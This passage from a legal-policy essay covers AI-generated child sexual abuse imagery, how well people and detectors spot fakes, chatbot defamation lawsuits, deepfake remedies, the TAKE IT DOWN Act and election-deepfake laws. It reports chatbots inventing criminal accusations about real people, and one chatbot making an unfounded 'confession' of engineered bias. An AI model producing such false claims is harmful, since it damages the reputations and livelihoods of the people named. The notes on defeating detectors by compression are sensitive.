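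Software complicates this rule. In 2020, Japan's Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who had sold computer graphics of naked girls based on photographs taken decades earlier. The court held that it made no difference that the girl in the photographs had since grown up. To win the conviction, prosecutors had to match the graphics to the photographs one by one, and the trial court accepted only three of 34 images as child pornography. An image generator draws on far more pictures than this man did, and it doesn't provide the originals for comparison.

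## Telling generated images from photographs, and who must prove which

One argument for appearance-based rules is that a law limited to real victims cannot work if any defendant can claim that the child in the picture was generated. The US Supreme Court rejected this argument in 2002, when realistic fakes were rare. Whether it holds today depends on how well people can recognise generated images and on what other evidence a case contains.

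### What the counts include

The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, to which American companies must report CSAM they find. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* records 1.5 million reports connected with generative AI in 2025, up from 67,000 in 2024. Most of the increase came from Amazon, which sent 1.1 million of the reports after scanning material it had gathered to train AI models.

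For six months, journalists and a Senate press release treated reporting figures for early 2025 as evidence of a flood of synthetic abuse images. Riana Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explains the mistake. The reporting form had a single "Generative AI" box, which covered both real images in training data and images made by a model. Amazon's software was looking for matches with known images of real victims, and the company said that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. It had also set the matching threshold so loosely that a high percentage of matches were false alarms.

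NCMEC has since published a breakdown, in NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*:

| Subject of the report | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon's scans of training data | 1.1 million |
| Users processing or altering a CSAM file with AI, with no text prompt in the report | over 145,000 |
| Some connection with AI, but too little information to say what | over 133,000 |
| Users trying to generate CSAM from an uploaded file and a text prompt | over 30,000 |
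| CSAM that companies found in training data (excluding Amazon's reports) | over 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | over 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | over 3,000 |

NCMEC also says that 182,000 reports involved offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" such material. That figure combines three rows of the table, and about four-fifths of the reports concern people using AI on existing CSAM files. In a separate count of files, NCMEC staff labelled about 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated between 2023 and 2025. Companies sent 61.8 million files in 2025 alone, so the labelled share is well below 1%.

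The British figures are smaller because analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) assess each item. IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) reports 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025. The 4,586 still images among them made up about 1% of all the abuse images the hotline recorded that year, according to IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) counts reports instead of items and gives 491 for the same year. Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) gives 6,310 still images for the first half of 2026, about 40% more than in all of 2025.

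These figures are probably too low, because IWF analysts record an image as AI-generated only if its source or metadata identifies it as such. They used to look for an overly polished finish, but in 2025 they found many generated images that were grainy and badly lit, like ordinary snapshots. Sometimes they recognise a fake only because they know the victim and that the scene never happened. The counts also include new images of real victims, so they do not show how many images depict no real person.

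### How well people and software recognise fakes

People do fairly well on clean portraits. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) drew on a study in which 1,667 adults judged faces one at a time. Half were real photographs, and the rest came from two image generators available in July 2025. Participants were right 85% of the time, calling about 14% of the real photographs AI and accepting about 15% of the fakes. Accuracy fell from 88% among people in their twenties to 66% among those in their sixties, so jurors' ages could matter.

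Some generated images are hard to tell from photographs. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, used the kind of photographs people submit in consumer disputes, such as dented cars and spoiled food. The 136 lay participants scored 64.8% overall and about 50% on images from the two strongest generators, no better than guessing. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, found 54% accuracy among 165 people who saw deliberately difficult examples. Training helps somewhat. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), a 30-minute lesson improved the judgments of US government analysts, though the experiment took place in 2024, before the current generators.

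General-purpose AI models now beat young adults on the portraits. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 92.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 caught all 132 fakes but labelled 22.7% of the real photographs as AI-generated. By contrast, the four older models that Tan and colleagues tested never flagged a real photograph, but on average they caught only 5.9% of the images from the hardest generator. Their errors were strongly correlated, so asking a second model would have added little. Kim and colleagues found that about a quarter of the models' answers changed at least once when they repeated the test with different practice examples, an inconsistency that a defence lawyer could easily attack in cross-examination.

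Specialised detectors are often very accurate on images from the generators they were trained on. In *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026), one off-the-shelf detector scored 98.9% on early versions of Stable Diffusion, but 72.1% on OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and 60.2% on GPT-Image-1.5. *SSAFE* (2026) reports that a detector's accuracy on real photographs also varied with its training data, from 29.7% to 98.3%.

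Ordinary handling makes generated images harder to detect, because messaging apps and websites shrink and compress pictures, which removes the fine traces that many detectors rely on. *Déjà VAE* (2026) found that resizing an image and saving it again as a JPEG, or blurring it slightly, lowered trained detectors' scores by 19 to 27 percentage points. *REALIS* (2026) measured how often a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random photograph, where 0.5 is guessing. For off-the-shelf detectors, the average fell from 0.72 on clean images to 0.54 on distorted ones. Some newer detectors hold up better. One in *DailyBench* (2026) still scored between 74% and 85% on three difficult generators under heavy compression, which is useful for sorting files but weak as proof of a crime.

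These tests used lawful images. Abuse images may be easier or harder to classify, but few researchers can legally hold the material needed to find out.

### What an error rate means for a verdict

Suppose a prosecutor must prove that a picture shows a real child, and the only evidence is that GPT-5.6 Sol classified it as a photograph. The model's scores on the portraits imply that it correctly classified about 98.5% of real photographs and misclassified about 13% of fakes as real. At those rates, if half of 1,000 pictures are fake, it will classify about 493 photographs and 65 fakes as real, so about 12% of the pictures it classifies as real will be fake. Courts avoid putting a number on reasonable doubt, but a 12% chance that the picture shows no real child is surely enough to acquit.

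How often a picture judged real is actually fake depends heavily on how common fakes are. If 1% of the pictures are fake, roughly one in 750 of those judged real is fake. If 90% are fake, more than half of those judged real are fake. A prosecutor could cite the IWF's 1% figure, but the defendant could reply that he got his pictures from a forum for AI-generated material. Jurors who relied on the 1% would also be convicting him partly because fakes are rare in general, which is not evidence about this particular picture.

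Claude Fable 5 would be more useful to a prosecutor, even though it made more mistakes on real photographs. It missed none of the 132 fakes, so its miss rate on similar images is probably below 3%, and a "real" label from it would carry weight as evidence. But it would fail to label more than a fifth of genuine photographs as real, and a guilty defendant could show the jury that result. In court, a detector's overall accuracy therefore matters less than which mistake it tends to make and which side has the burden of proof.

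### Who has to prove where an image came from

If the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that an image shows a real child, the main risk is that people with genuine abuse images go free. American courts reduced that risk after 2002 by letting jurors decide from the pictures. In *United States v. Kimler* (2003), a federal appeals court held that prosecutors did not always need to call an expert or identify the child, because juries could still tell real images from virtual ones. That was reasonable in 2003, but if jurors now do no better than the participants in these experiments, the same approach could convict people whose pictures show no real child.

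Congress took a different approach in section 2252A(c) of the federal criminal code, which it rewrote in 2003. Under the "indistinguishable" definition of CSAM, the prosecution proves what the image looks like. The accused then has a defence if he shows it is more likely than not that nobody used an actual minor to make the image, or that everyone in it was an adult. He must generally give notice of the defence at least 14 days before trial, with the names of any experts. The defence that no actual minor was used does not apply to morphed images of identifiable children.

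This rule risks convicting people whose images are lawful but who cannot prove it. Someone who generated a picture may have the prompt, model and settings, which can be enough to reproduce it, but someone who downloaded it may have no idea who made it. Justice Kennedy raised this problem in 2002 about the earlier version of the defence, arguing that if the government finds it hard to prove an image's origin, an innocent possessor will find it at least as hard. Even the maker takes a risk, because proving that he generated the picture may also prove that he produced an obscene image, which is an offence under section 1466A.

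If prosecutors charge obscenity from the start, nobody has to decide whether the child exists, but the jury has to decide whether the image is obscene, and jurors in different places may disagree. An obscenity charge also fails if a picture shows a real child in a sexual pose but is not obscene, even though a CSAM charge would have succeeded with proof that the child was real. This could affect many cases, since the IWF put 64% of the AI-generated images it identified in 2025 in its least severe category, nude or partly nude children in sexual poses. English law avoids both the difficulty and mistakes about origin because a pseudo-photograph need only be indecent, but it therefore also punishes people whose images involved no child.

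A legislature could instead create a rebuttable presumption. Courts would assume that a realistic image shows a real child until the accused produced some evidence to the contrary, and the prosecution would then have to prove that the child was real. If a line of metadata is enough evidence, guilty people can escape conviction by typing one in, but if a court expects a forensic expert, a defendant who cannot afford one may be convicted over a lawful picture. In the United States, under *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), a presumption cannot relieve prosecutors of their duty to persuade the jury on an element of the crime. A judge could probably tell jurors that they may, but not that they must, infer that a realistic picture shows a real child.

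American prosecutors can also base a charge on what the defendant believed about the material. In *United States v. Williams* (2008), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on offering or requesting material as CSAM, even if the material is virtual or does not exist. Prosecutors can often prove such a belief from messages, but this approach works badly against someone who says he thought a genuine photograph was generated.

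### What Justice Thomas left open

The majority in 2002 did not decide whether a better defence for the accused could save a ban on virtual images. It found the defence in the 1996 law inadequate, partly because people charged with possession could not use it. But Justice Thomas, concurring, wrote that if technology made the laws on real CSAM impossible to enforce, the government should be free to regulate virtual images with "an appropriate affirmative defense or some other narrowly drawn restriction".

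Section 2252A(c) now covers possession and wholly generated images, which addresses some of the majority's objections, but the Supreme Court has not ruled on whether it is enough. Thomas's condition is also hard to meet, because he wrote of impossibility and these prosecutions can become much harder without becoming impossible. The government had no acquittal to cite in 2002, and in 2026 the IWF still described the use of the "deepfake defence", in which real images are passed off as generated, as limited. A government relying on Thomas's concurrence would need to cite acquittals, or cases that prosecutors dropped because they could not prove a child was real. Dropped cases leave little public record, so the problem may be larger than it looks.

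### How prosecutors combined charges against Koppenhaver

In June 2024, a customer in a coffee shop in Springfield, Missouri, reported that Jeremy Koppenhaver was trying to make CSAM with AI on the shop's internet connection. Police seized his laptop, which held CSAM of real children as well as AI-generated images. Prosecutors charged the two kinds of material separately, with one count of receiving child pornography and one of producing obscene visual representations of child sexual abuse, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office. The trial began on 1 June 2026, and the next day the jury convicted him on both counts after about 50 minutes.

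Because prosecutors charged both receipt and production, they did not need one theory to cover every picture. They had images of real children for the receipt count, and for the production count they had to prove obscenity but not that the abuse shown had happened. The federal ban on morphed images might not have covered the pictures in the production count, which showed female celebrities as minors. Under that ban, an adult counts as an identifiable minor only if the maker used an image of her as a child. By charging production rather than possession, prosecutors also avoided a defense based on the right to keep obscene material at home, on which Steven Anderegg relied in another circuit.

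Computer data showed that Koppenhaver had used an image-generation website, so nobody had to guess the origin of the AI images from their appearance. His web searches showed that he had been looking for CSAM. Investigators also found photographs of nude girls into which he had edited nude images of himself. A detector might well flag such a picture as manipulated even though the girl in it is real.

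### Evidence from outside the picture

Critics of appearance-based rules can point to cases like Koppenhaver's. A seized device may contain prompts, model files, searches and messages that help show where an image came from. Investigators may also find other photographs taken in the same room. Hash matching helps with older material, and many reported images are repeats. Only 48% of the 29.4 million images companies sent NCMEC in 2025 were unique. If NCMEC logged a photograph in 2015, a generator released in 2022 cannot have made it, and if police have identified the child, an officer can say so in court. But as Amazon's false alarms show, someone should compare the files before treating a loose match as proof.

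Provenance data can also help. Gazis and colleagues describe signed records that travel with a file and show where it came from, so nobody has to judge whether it looks fake. These records are better at confirming an honest source than at exposing a dishonest one, because a missing record proves little. The IWF found that offenders prefer open-source models, which they can run offline, and that they can often remove all the metadata.

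These methods settle many cases, probably including most in which police seize the maker's own computer. They are weakest for a new image that someone downloaded from a stranger. There may be no hash match, no prompt and no camera, and the defendant may know no more about the image's origin than the police do. The outcome then depends on who bears the burden of proof. The defendant goes free if the prosecution must prove that the image shows a real child, but he may go to prison if he must prove that it doesn't. No public figures show how common such cases are.

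### Searching for children who do not exist

Generated images also take up investigators' time before anyone is charged. An officer who finds an unfamiliar picture has to work out whether a child is in danger. If the officer wrongly treats a photograph as generated, the abuse may continue. The opposite mistake sends a team looking for a child who does not exist while other children wait. The IWF compares this work to finding a needle in a haystack. The newest images have no hash match and may show ongoing abuse.

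Under a ban on all realistic images, such as England's, prosecutors need not prove that the child in an image exists. The ban does little to help police directly, because they still have to find out whether a real child needs rescuing. It saves them work only if it reduces the number of generated images, and nobody has measured whether it does.

Better labelling would help under any trigger. Between 2023 and 2025, companies marked about 11,000 of their reported files as AI-generated, while NCMEC's staff identified 158,000. Pfefferkorn urged NCMEC to replace its single checkbox with a form that records how AI was involved. NCMEC replied that it had begun a multi-year redesign, but that its reports would still be only as good as the information companies chose to provide.

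## Can victims win when they must prove harm?

Under a harm-based rule, a person who sues over an AI output has to find whoever is responsible, show that other people could take the output as fact, prove that the defendant was at fault, prove a loss, and then collect the money. Failing at any stage is enough to lose. Someone defamed by a chatbot can usually find a defendant who can pay, but struggles to prove fault and loss. The injury to someone shown in a sexual deepfake is often obvious, but the maker may be anonymous or unable to pay.

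### The chatbot lawsuits

Courts in the United States and Germany have considered several claims that resemble the false claim of a fraud conviction (C):

- *Walters v. OpenAI*: ChatGPT told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters stood accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 without a trial.
- *Wolf River Electric v. Google*: AI Overviews, the generated summaries above Google's search results, said that a Minnesota solar company faced a lawsuit from the state's attorney general. There was no such lawsuit. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to state court because Google had missed the deadline for moving it, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) recounts.
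- Starbuck's suits: Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta and then Google over invented accusations. He and Meta settled in August 2025, according to ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says*. In July 2026 a Delaware judge, Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, refused to dismiss the case against Google.
- The Munich case: AI Overviews linked a group of publishing companies to fraud. A German court held Google liable, and Google said in June 2026 that it would appeal, as reported by Foo (2026), in *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*.

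### Whose statement it is

Finding the company behind a chatbot is easy, but the company may deny that the statement is its own. In the Munich case, the false summary drew on a warning notice about a different company that authorities suspected of illegal practices. According to UTS (2026), Google argued that it was only passing on what other websites said. European law protects a search engine that does this unless someone notifies it of an obvious violation and it fails to act.

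According to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*, the court disagreed because the answers combined material from several websites under headings that none of those websites had used, such as "characteristics of the alleged fraud scheme", and because they responded directly to the user's question instead of listing links. If the ruling survives the appeal, a German claimant will not have to identify which website the model misrepresented.

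American courts have said less on this point. In the Starbuck case, Google assumed for the purposes of its motion that an AI output can be defamatory, so the judge did not have to decide the question. None of the American rulings depended on the federal immunity for hosting other people's content. In England, it is still undecided who counts as the publisher of a chatbot's statement, according to *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026).

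### Whether readers took it as fact

Walters failed at this stage because the journalist who read the statement, Frederick Riehl, had reason to doubt it. Riehl knew ChatGPT's faults and had seen its disclaimers. He also sat on the board of the foundation whose money Walters had supposedly taken, and he knew that his version of ChatGPT had no information as recent as the lawsuit he was asking about.

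The disclaimers helped OpenAI a great deal, but they were only part of the evidence, which concerned a well-informed reader. As noted on Eric Goldman's blog, lawsuits of this kind would be over if disclaimers alone could defeat a claim. Tedone doubts that courts will keep giving disclaimers so much weight as people come to rely on AI at work and stop checking its answers. An employer who asks a chatbot about a job applicant may have seen the same warning so often that they no longer notice it.

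Google made the same argument in the Starbuck case, but it has not succeeded so far. The Georgia court had ruled after both sides had gathered evidence, whereas the Delaware judge had only Starbuck's complaint, which did not mention any disclaimer. She could not tell what Google's warnings had said, how prominent they were, or whether the people who read about Starbuck had seen them. Delaware law is also more favorable to claimants on this point, because they need to prove only that a reader would understand the statement as defamatory, not that a reader believed it.

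Wolf River has the best evidence that people believed the false summary. The company first heard of the problem from clients who had cancelled, according to The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025). In March 2025 another customer asked about the supposed lawsuit. The complaint alleges that this customer ended a $150,000 contract even after the chief executive explained that the story was false. The January ruling concerned only which court should hear the case, so it did not consider how much Google's disclaimers protect it. The disclaimers will be a weak defence where customers read the summary and acted on it.

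Claimants also struggle to show how many people saw a statement. A newspaper prints the same article for every reader, but a chatbot generates a new answer each time, and only the company has the records. Starbuck's figure of 2,843,917 readers came from the output of Google's AI, which supposedly stated that it had given that many users false information about him. Google replied that Starbuck could not allege that its AI routinely produces falsehoods and then rely on its output as evidence. The judge let the figure stand because Delaware requires only that a claim be possible at this stage. Federal courts require a claim to be plausible, and one of them might well have disregarded the number. A chatbot does not normally have access to usage records, so the figure was probably made up, as the accusations were.

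Starbuck has better evidence from two people who approached him in person. One asked whether the assault allegations were true, and the other seemed to believe he had taken part in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. But he does not name either of them in his complaint, and his lawyer conceded in court that they would eventually have to be identified and questioned.

### Proving fault

Walters had an audience of 1.2 million for each quarter-hour of his programme, so the judge treated him as a public figure who had to prove actual malice. Walters argued that OpenAI had marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that it produced false information. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in its efforts to reduce such errors, and Walters offered no expert of his own. The disclaimers helped OpenAI here too, because warning users counted as taking care.

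His claim also failed under the easier negligence standard. According to Eric Goldman's blog, judging developers by industry practice is a problem because OpenAI is so large that it more or less sets the standard it has to meet, and a smaller company may be unable to afford that standard. A claimant also has to pay an expert to explain what OpenAI should have done, while the defendant holds most of the relevant information.

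One of Starbuck's two theories of actual malice is that Google deliberately designed its AI to damage people whose politics its executives dislike. The evidence is another confession from the chatbot, which allegedly described a "deliberate, engineered bias". *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) describes this as a chatbot informing on its maker. The judge called the theory sensational but allowed it to proceed because nobody had yet established whether the AI can examine its own design. Such a confession is a poor basis for a verdict, because language models readily agree with users' accusations and have no special knowledge of what executives intended.

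Starbuck also argues that Google knew about the falsehoods and did nothing. He complained publicly in December 2023, after an earlier Google chatbot linked him to a white supremacist. A Google employee tried to help him, failed, and told him two months later that she had resigned. His formal letters reached Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025. All 22 statements he is suing over came after those letters, between 14 August and 17 October.

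This theory is much stronger, though it still has gaps. An institution does not have a state of mind, so Starbuck must eventually prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that the particular people responsible for the outputs acted with actual malice. The judge thought these people might include the legal department. The letters also have to match the later statements, because knowing that a chatbot has falsely accused a man of one crime does not mean knowing that it will accuse him of another. The accusation about the Capitol riot appears four times on the list, so if the letters mentioned it, Google will find it harder to claim it did not know about that one.

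For public figures, notice is probably the only realistic way to prove actual malice, since no employee normally reads an answer before the user does. Relying on notice favours people who discover the falsehood early and can pay a lawyer to write letters. The publishers in Munich had similar evidence, because a search after they had sent Google a formal warning produced much the same answer as before.

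Wolf River is in a better position because it appears to be a private company, so it can probably win by proving negligence. Its executives say they tried to correct the errors with Google's tools before they sued. A jury could find that a careful company would have fixed the summary, without having to find that anyone at Google knew it was false.

### Proving a loss

Walters conceded that he had suffered no harm and said that he was not seeking damages, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025). He could not get punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction, as Georgia law requires. He could not get presumed damages because there was no harm to presume, and because the subject was of public concern, which required him to prove actual malice.

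Starbuck may have to prove his loss under the law of Tennessee, where he lives, because courts there do not presume damages. But Tennessee counts emotional distress as an injury, so he does not have to show that he lost money. He says he fears that someone will attack him or his family over crimes he did not commit, and that the murder of Charlie Kirk, another conservative commentator, worsened this fear. The judge found this enough for the case to continue under either state's law.

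Wolf River's figures are far larger. In March 2025 it told Google that the false statements had cost it $24.7 million in 2024. By June it estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. A customer's statement that they cancelled because of Google is excellent evidence about one contract, but most of a sum that size must come from customers who never called or never explained. Google will presumably argue that many of them had other reasons. Even so, The Volokh Conspiracy considers this case considerably stronger than earlier ones of its kind.

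Someone a chatbot falsely calls a convicted fraudster (C) will seldom have evidence like Wolf River's. Customers who cancel a contract often say why, but an employer who reads the answer and rejects an applicant usually gives no reason. If the applicant later asks the chatbot the same question, it may answer differently. Requiring proof of loss therefore favors businesses with many customers who explain their decisions over the individuals whom a false accusation could hurt most.

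Of the American cases, the Meta settlement comes closest to a win. It came before any ruling on the merits, so later claimants cannot cite it as precedent.

### Suing over a sexual deepfake

People shown in sexual deepfakes can also sue for defamation. Ross (2026) argues in *Pornographic Deepfakes and Ugly Social Facts* that these images often meet the basic elements of the claim. A realistic deepfake falsely depicts a woman as having posed nude or taken part in pornography. It is about her, other people see it, and it tends to lower her standing in her community.

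Ross worries that some judges ask whether a statement *should* harm someone's reputation as well as whether it would. In *Yonaty v. Mincolla* (2012), for example, a New York appeals court stopped presuming harm from a false statement that someone is gay, because the old presumption treated being gay as shameful. A judge could similarly reason that nobody should think less of a woman for posing nude, and dismiss her claim to avoid endorsing a backward view.

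Ross warns that this approach has a drawback, because the woman's reputation suffers whether or not it should. The warning is convincing, since dismissing her claim on principle will not change the mind of an employer who has seen the video. But the alternative is also unpleasant for her, because to win she may have to argue in open court that people she knows now despise her for something she never did.

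The labelled nude (B) is a harder case because a clear label usually defeats a defamation claim, though a faint watermark that viewers overlook may not protect the maker. If someone else crops out the label and reposts the picture, the woman depicted can sue that person for publishing a new falsehood, but they may be even harder to find than the maker.

A claimant can instead sue for intentional infliction of emotional distress, which covers outrageous conduct that causes severe suffering and does not generally require a false statement. Public figures face an additional barrier. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), a pornographic magazine had printed a mock advertisement, labelled in small print as a parody, in which the preacher Jerry Falwell described having sex with his mother. The Supreme Court held that a public figure cannot recover for distress over such a publication without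 proving that it contained a false statement of fact made with actual malice. An actress shown in a fake nude labelled as fake would have to persuade a court that a sexual image differs from a written insult. A woman who is not a public figure has a better chance, but she must prove that her distress was severe.

A victim must first identify the maker. An American claimant can sue an unnamed defendant and ask a court to order the website or internet provider to reveal who it is. But courts protect anonymous speech. In *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), the Delaware Supreme Court required a defamation claimant to produce enough evidence to survive a motion for summary judgment before learning the speaker's name. English courts can order a third party to disclose a wrongdoer's identity, at the claimant's expense. The claim may go no further if the search leads to a foreign server or a disposable account.

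If the person responsible turns out to be a teenager or a former boyfriend, a victim may win and still collect very little. The fixed damages in the DEFIANCE bill would not change how much the defendant can pay, and an award of money does not remove copies of the image.

### What happened when England required intent

Criminal law moves most of these costs to the state, but prosecutors then have to prove whatever the offence requires. England and Wales has tried offences with and without an intent requirement.

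In 2015 Parliament made it a crime to disclose a private sexual photograph or film without the consent of the person in it, if the discloser intended to cause that person distress. Under the statute, a court could not infer this intention merely because distress was the natural and probable result. A man who posted pictures of a former girlfriend to amuse his friends could therefore say that he had hoped she would never find out. Someone who sold the pictures or shared them for sexual pleasure could say the same. The offence also excluded images that were sexual only because someone had altered them, so it did not cover most deepfakes, whatever the motive.

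The Law Commission, which recommends law reform in England and Wales, concluded in 2022 that the intent requirement hindered prosecutions. It proposed a basic offence that depended on lack of consent, with more serious offences for people with particular motives. Parliament largely adopted this structure in the Online Safety Act 2023, and the new offences took effect in January 2024. Sharing an intimate image without consent, and without a reasonable belief in consent, is now a crime whatever the motive. If the sharer intended to cause alarm, distress or humiliation, or acted for sexual gratification, the maximum sentence rises to two years. The offences also cover images that only appear to show the person, such as deepfakes.

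Intent therefore still matters in English law, but mainly for sentencing. Prosecutors can bring a case without proving a malicious motive, but proving one lets them charge the more serious offence.

Under the older law, about 4% of the intimate-image offences recorded between January 2019 and July 2022 ended in a charge or summons, according to figures the charity Refuge obtained from police forces. The intent requirement cannot explain all of that, since police also had trouble getting evidence from phones and many victims withdrew. A higher charge rate under the new law would not prove much about intent either, because the 2023 Act made other changes at the same time. It covered deepfakes, and it gave victims the lifelong anonymity that complainants in sexual cases have, which probably makes them more willing to continue. The main argument for dropping the requirement is that prosecutors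 had to prove that the man wanted to hurt the victim, when her complaint was that he had shared the picture without asking.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

Congress combined several triggers in the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which the president signed on 19 May 2025. The Act covers genuine intimate images as well as "digital forgeries", meaning intimate images of an identifiable person that someone has made or altered with technology and that a reasonable viewer could not distinguish from authentic ones. Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) sets out the elements, which for forgeries are as follows:

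| Rule | What must be present | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a forgery of an adult | No consent, and harm that the publisher intended or caused | Up to 2 years in prison |
| Publishing a forgery of a minor | Intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the minor, or to arouse anyone sexually | Up to 3 years in prison |
| Threatening to publish a forgery | A purpose of intimidation, coercion, extortion or causing mental distress | Up to 18 months, or 30 months if it shows a minor |
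| Removal by a platform | A signed notice from the person shown, or a representative, stating a good-faith belief that there was no consent | Removal within 48 hours |

For adults, the image must also show something that the person had not voluntarily exposed in public or commercially and that is not a matter of public concern.

The adult offence avoids the main weakness of the 2015 English law. A prosecutor who cannot prove that the publisher meant to cause harm can instead prove that he caused it, and psychological harm counts. The victim's own account of her distress may be enough, though she has to give it in court and be cross-examined. The offence does not apply to someone who makes an image but does not publish it.

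When the victim is a minor, prosecutors don't have to prove lack of consent or actual harm under the Act, but they must always prove one of the listed purposes. Oddly, this means that someone who carelessly posts a forgery and causes serious distress can be guilty under the Act if the victim is 30 but not if she is 15. Prosecutors may still be able to use CSAM laws, and a jury will often infer an intent to humiliate when someone sends a fake nude around a school.

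A labelled nude (B) may escape the offence because of the resemblance test. If a court treats the label as part of the picture, a reasonable viewer can tell that the image is not authentic, so it is not a digital forgery, no matter how much harm it does. The maker could then avoid the offence by adding a caption. A court could prevent this by ignoring the label and judging only the depiction.

The Act does not define "publish", so its meaning is also uncertain. The Congressional Research Service notes that a court could read it as making something generally known, which would exclude a private message to one person. At least one federal court has read publishing more broadly, in a case about direct messages on Twitter. If both readings are reasonable, a court may have to choose the one that favours the defendant. Much of the sharing among classmates happens in private messages, so the narrow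 reading would leave a large gap in the Act's coverage.

### Removal without proof

The criminal offences took effect immediately, but platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a system for removing images. The duty applies to public websites and apps that mainly carry users' content, and to sites that regularly publish non-consensual intimate images. It does not apply to email or broadband providers. After a platform receives a valid notice, it must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies.

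The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, enforces the removal duty by treating a failure to comply reasonably as an unfair or deceptive practice. It can enforce this duty even against non-profit platforms, which it usually cannot regulate. If a platform ignores a victim's notice, she can complain to the agency, but the Act does not give her a right to sue.

It is unclear whether the removal duty covers deepfakes. The criminal provisions mention "intimate visual depictions" and "digital forgeries" separately, while the removal provisions mention only the first, so a platform could argue that Congress meant to leave forgeries out. The better reading is probably that they are included, because the Act defines a digital forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction.

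This part of the Act spares the person shown nearly every obstacle she would face in a lawsuit, including having to find the maker, prove fault or show a loss. She only has to identify the image, state briefly why she believes it is not consensual, and give her signature and contact details.

Civil-liberties groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, object that this also makes false notices easy. A claim that consent was absent triggers removal, and a platform usually cannot check that claim within 48 hours. Because a platform risks FTC action if it leaves a picture up but is immune if it removes a lawful one in good faith, the safe course is to remove every reported picture. Critics also worry about political use. In March 2025, President Trump told Congress that he planned to use the law for himself because, he said, nobody was treated worse online.

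American copyright law has long had a similar notice system with more protection against abuse. Someone whose post is removed after a copyright notice can send a counter-notice to have it restored, and can sue anyone who knowingly misrepresented that it infringed. The TAKE IT DOWN Act has neither safeguard. A notice under the Act also does not have to address whether the image is a matter of public concern, although that can decide a criminal case. A politician could therefore demand the removal of a newsworthy photograph even though publishing it was not a crime.

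The objection is strongest for lawful pornography and for news images that contain nudity. It is weaker for the parody with a candidate's cloned voice (D) and for text such as the false fraud claim (C), because an honest notice can only concern an intimate image, and a platform can easily see that neither example is an intimate image. A dishonest notice about an obviously clothed politician should fail for the same reason if someone reviews it.

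A platform can restore a picture that it removed wrongly, but it cannot recall copies that spread while a victim was gathering evidence. This difference justifies removing an intimate image before anyone has proved harm, but not refusing to restore a lawful one. Congress could add a counter-notice process and a penalty for knowingly false claims without requiring more proof from victims at the start.

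## How much lawful speech do resemblance rules catch?

Election deepfakes are a good test of how much lawful speech a rule based on resemblance catches, because a realistic political clip could be fraud, satire or ordinary comment, and all three can look the same. Sexual deepfakes are less useful as a test, since a realistic sexual image of someone who never agreed to it usually wrongs that person.

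Nobody has measured precisely how much lawful speech resemblance rules catch. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in elections and found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. The cases came from a *WIRED* magazine database rather than a random sample, and some of the 39 would not have fooled anyone. But the figure suggests that a ban on realistic political fakes that ignored their purpose would catch a lot of legitimate material.

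### How states define a forbidden fake

The advocacy group Public Citizen counted 28 states with laws on election deepfakes by the end of 2025, and the number has probably grown since. There is no federal equivalent. Shapanka saw no consensus emerging among the states in *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms* (September 2026). Most of the laws allow a deepfake if it carries a disclosure, but Minnesota and Texas ban some outright.

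Minnesota's law has most of the usual elements. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) quotes the 2023 text, which made it a crime to share a clip if:

- the clip is "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe" it shows something the person did not say or do;
- the sharer knows, or reasonably should know, that it is a deepfake;
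- an election is no more than 90 days away;
- the person depicted has not consented; and
- the sharer intends to injure a candidate or influence the result.

In 2024 the legislature extended the period and added a penalty for state and local candidates, who forfeit their nomination or office if they break the law.

This law requires resemblance, lack of consent and intended harm. The last two conditions exclude very little in politics, because satirists rarely have a candidate's consent and usually hope to influence the vote. Whether a clip is lawful therefore depends mostly on how realistic it is.

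### The Harris parody and California's two laws

On 26 July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who publishes political videos as "Mr Reagan", posted a mock campaign advertisement for Kamala Harris, then Vice President, in which an AI clone of her voice calls her the "ultimate diversity hire". The video is a real example of the parody with a candidate's cloned voice (D). Kohls labelled it as parody, but Elon Musk shared it on X without that label. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, denounced the video and on 17 September signed two bills on election deepfakes. Kohls sued the same day, according to his lawyers' account in Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024). The satirical website The Babylon Bee, X and the video platform Rumble later brought their own challenges.
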